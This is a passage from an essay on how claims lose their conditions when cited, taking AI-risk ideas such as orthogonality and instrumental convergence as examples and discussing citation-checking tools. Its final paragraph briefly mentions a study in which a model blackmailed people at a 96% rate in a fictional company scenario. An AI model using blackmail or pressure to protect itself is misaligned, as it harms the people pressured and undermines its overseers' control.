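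### Corrections and maps of claims

METR attaches dated corrections to its time-horizon measurements, so anyone who visits the page will see them. The corrections don't help people who have already read or copied the old version. Bott and colleagues describe experiments in which participants read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and later that the closet had been empty. Many participants still mentioned the cylinders when asked about the cause.

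A correction by the original author may not be enough either. The design writer Don Norman popularised the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance", which roughly means what an object or place allows someone to do. Critics argued that Norman's version differed from Gibson's. Norman later published an erratum, but other researchers kept repeating the misinterpretation, according to *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

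A more ambitious idea is to publish claims in a form that computers can follow from one paper to the next. *Micropublications* proposes a format that links each statement in a biomedical paper to the data, methods or citations that support it. Its example is one of the claims Greenberg traced, that β amyloid builds up in muscle fibres before other abnormalities appear. In its map of that claim, the citations lead back to papers that don't contain the supporting data. One of them, an article in *Lancet Neurology*, just states the claim as fact.

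A map like this would make it obvious when a claim has no evidence behind it. It would be less good at showing that a condition had disappeared, unless its maker recorded the conditions separately. For the orthogonality thesis, a person or program would also have to notice that Armstrong defended a narrower version than Bostrom's, then record the difference on the map.

### Who checks the citations?

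Peer reviewers could catch lost conditions before publication, but they rarely have time. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 more, all from AI and human-computer interaction. Of those surveyed, 88% said lack of time made it hard to check whether citations supported a paper's claims, and 63% had trouble finding the relevant passage in the source. One interviewee said that unless you know a field well, "90% of the citations can't be verified". Fang and colleagues also read the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six conferences, and none explained how to judge whether a citation supports its sentence.

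Fewer than 5% of invitees completed the survey, and those who did may care about citations more than most. If so, the typical reviewer checks even less than the respondents do.

Fang and colleagues asked what tools would help. The most common request, from 72 people, was for a tool that finds the exact supporting passage, while 38 responses asked for help judging whether a claim matches its source. Authors could do part of this now by saying which passage they are citing. Fang and colleagues recommend that citation systems let authors add a short reason for choosing that passage.

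The study says that current AI tools can't yet verify whether a source supports a claim, but it didn't test a tool for doing this. Its accuracy figures are for a different task, working out which paper a passage refers to, which an AI agent got right 35% of the time and people got right 70% of the time. Those figures are little evidence of whether the models of late 2026 can compare a sentence with a source they already have.

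An automatic check would also have to test whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. The similarity score that Chen and colleagues used gave a high mark to a citation that had turned an association into possible prevention. The overstatement detector built by James and colleagues is closer to what is needed, and it became more accurate after training on examples of this task. But it compares a claim with evidence from the same paper, so it is better suited to authors checking their own abstracts than to people checking a citation. Asking a chatbot to be accurate isn't a dependable substitute, since that made most of the models in Peters and Chin-Yee's main comparison generalise more.

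Even Fang and colleagues' paper on miscitation contains a citation that a good checker should flag. They present it as a finding that four in five authors hadn't fully read the works they cited, but Simkin and Roychowdhury had only estimated this from copied misprints.

### Four sentences, rewritten

The table shows one overstated sentence for each of the four claims, what is missing from it, and a corrected version of at most 25 words.

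| Claim | Overstated version | What is missing | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | A machine's goals "are essentially arbitrary" (Denkenberger and colleagues) | Modal strength: this is possible, not necessarily likely | Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals: in principle, a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. |
| Instrumental convergence | "all advanced AIs will pursue these instrumental goals" (LessWrong wiki) | Quantity: many agents, not all. Modal strength: likely, not certain. Conditions: a wide range of goals and situations | Survival and resources help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably seek them. |
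| Utility maximisation | "All behavior can be rationalized as EU maximization" (Shah's heading) | Conditions: utility can depend on everything that has happened | Any behaviour maximises some utility function if utility can depend on the whole history, so that fact alone predicts nothing. |
| Scaling hypothesis | "Scale is all you need" (slogan) | Evidential status: a conjecture. Conditions: suitable network, data and tasks | Some researchers conjecture that enlarging a suitable neural network, with varied data and tasks and enough computing power, is enough for general intelligence. |

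The new versions are longer but would still fit in an abstract or a talk. They leave out minor exceptions, such as minds that want to be stupid.

The last one uses "is enough" rather than "could be enough" because an extra hedge can misreport a claim, just as a missing one can. The word "conjecture" already shows that nobody has established the claim. Adding "could" would turn it into a weaker conjecture, that scale might be enough, which many critics of the original would accept.

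### Before citing a claim

Someone about to cite one of these claims could check it in five steps:

1. Find the author's most careful statement of it, which may not be in the abstract, and note the edition. Bostrom's 2012 and 2014 versions differ.
2. Mark the words that say how certain the claim is, how many cases it covers, what it assumes, what it is about and what kind of evidence supports it.
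3. Look for later corrections and results. Someone may have removed a condition by proving it, or the figure may describe a model that is now out of date.
4. Write the new sentence and read it by itself, as a stranger would if someone quoted it.
5. Ask whether your own argument needs something stronger than the source supports. If it does, cite further evidence for the difference or weaken your conclusion.

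A writer who applied the second step to Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate would find the word "estimated" and the evidence from misprints. The writer could then say that an analysis of copied misprints suggests only about a fifth of citing authors had read the original. This wording is about as long as the version without the conditions.

The fifth step probably matters most for AI safety. If a writer cites Bostrom to show that a superintelligence will probably have bad goals, restoring "in principle" only makes it obvious that the citation doesn't support the conclusion.

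### The case for plain, strong statements

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe have good reasons to speak plainly. Most of the public will hear only a sentence or two, and a warning with four qualifications may not sound urgent. The IPCC's readers took wording meant to convey more than 90% confidence to mean about 70%, so the caution hid part of a real warning. Van der Bles and colleagues quote critics who argue that the push for openness about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good".

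Hedged messages also seem to spread less. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used a language model to score more than 2 million Twitter posts about research by how uncertain they sounded. A post that was one standard deviation more uncertain than the same person's usual posts got about 4% fewer shares. People whose posts were generally one standard deviation more uncertain than other people's got about 10% fewer shares.

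These are correlations, so Stavrova and colleagues also ran an experiment. They had ChatGPT write ten posts in two versions, one certain and one uncertain, and showed 292 people one version of each. People were slightly less willing to share the uncertain versions, found them less interesting and trusted them less. Bott's team found that caveats don't reduce interest, but they mostly added a caveat after the story, while Stavrova's team hedged the claim itself, which may explain the different results.

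The experiment probably exaggerates the disadvantage of an accurate hedge. One of the posts worded to sound certain said that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" the absorption of protein. The uncertain version said that the study "suggests" that it "might potentially enhance" it. The original post said that it "may increase" absorption. The experiment compared an overstatement with a version that had several hedges, and didn't include the original wording, which had only one.

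A plain sentence can still be conditional, which is the best reply to the case for strong statements. "We can't assume that a very intelligent machine will be kind" is short and worrying, and Bostrom's argument supports it. Writers can also warn of a danger without claiming that it is certain. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, and someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% can say so and still ask for urgent action.

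Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more news coverage than accurate ones. Exaggeration can also do harm later. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* describes how many news organisations reported early in the COVID-19 pandemic that masks were unnecessary, without saying how little anyone knew about them. The later change in advice fed public distrust. The article also criticises stock caveats such as "a single study showed", because they can still make a result sound too certain.

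Writing about AI often hedges too much. If every sentence contains "may" or "arguably", readers can't tell which doubts are serious and will probably start to ignore them all. A writer with room for only one condition should keep the one that would most change what a reader concludes or does. A summary of the orthogonality thesis should keep "in principle". A report of a 96% blackmail rate should say that the company was fictional and the researchers had deliberately left the model few other options.
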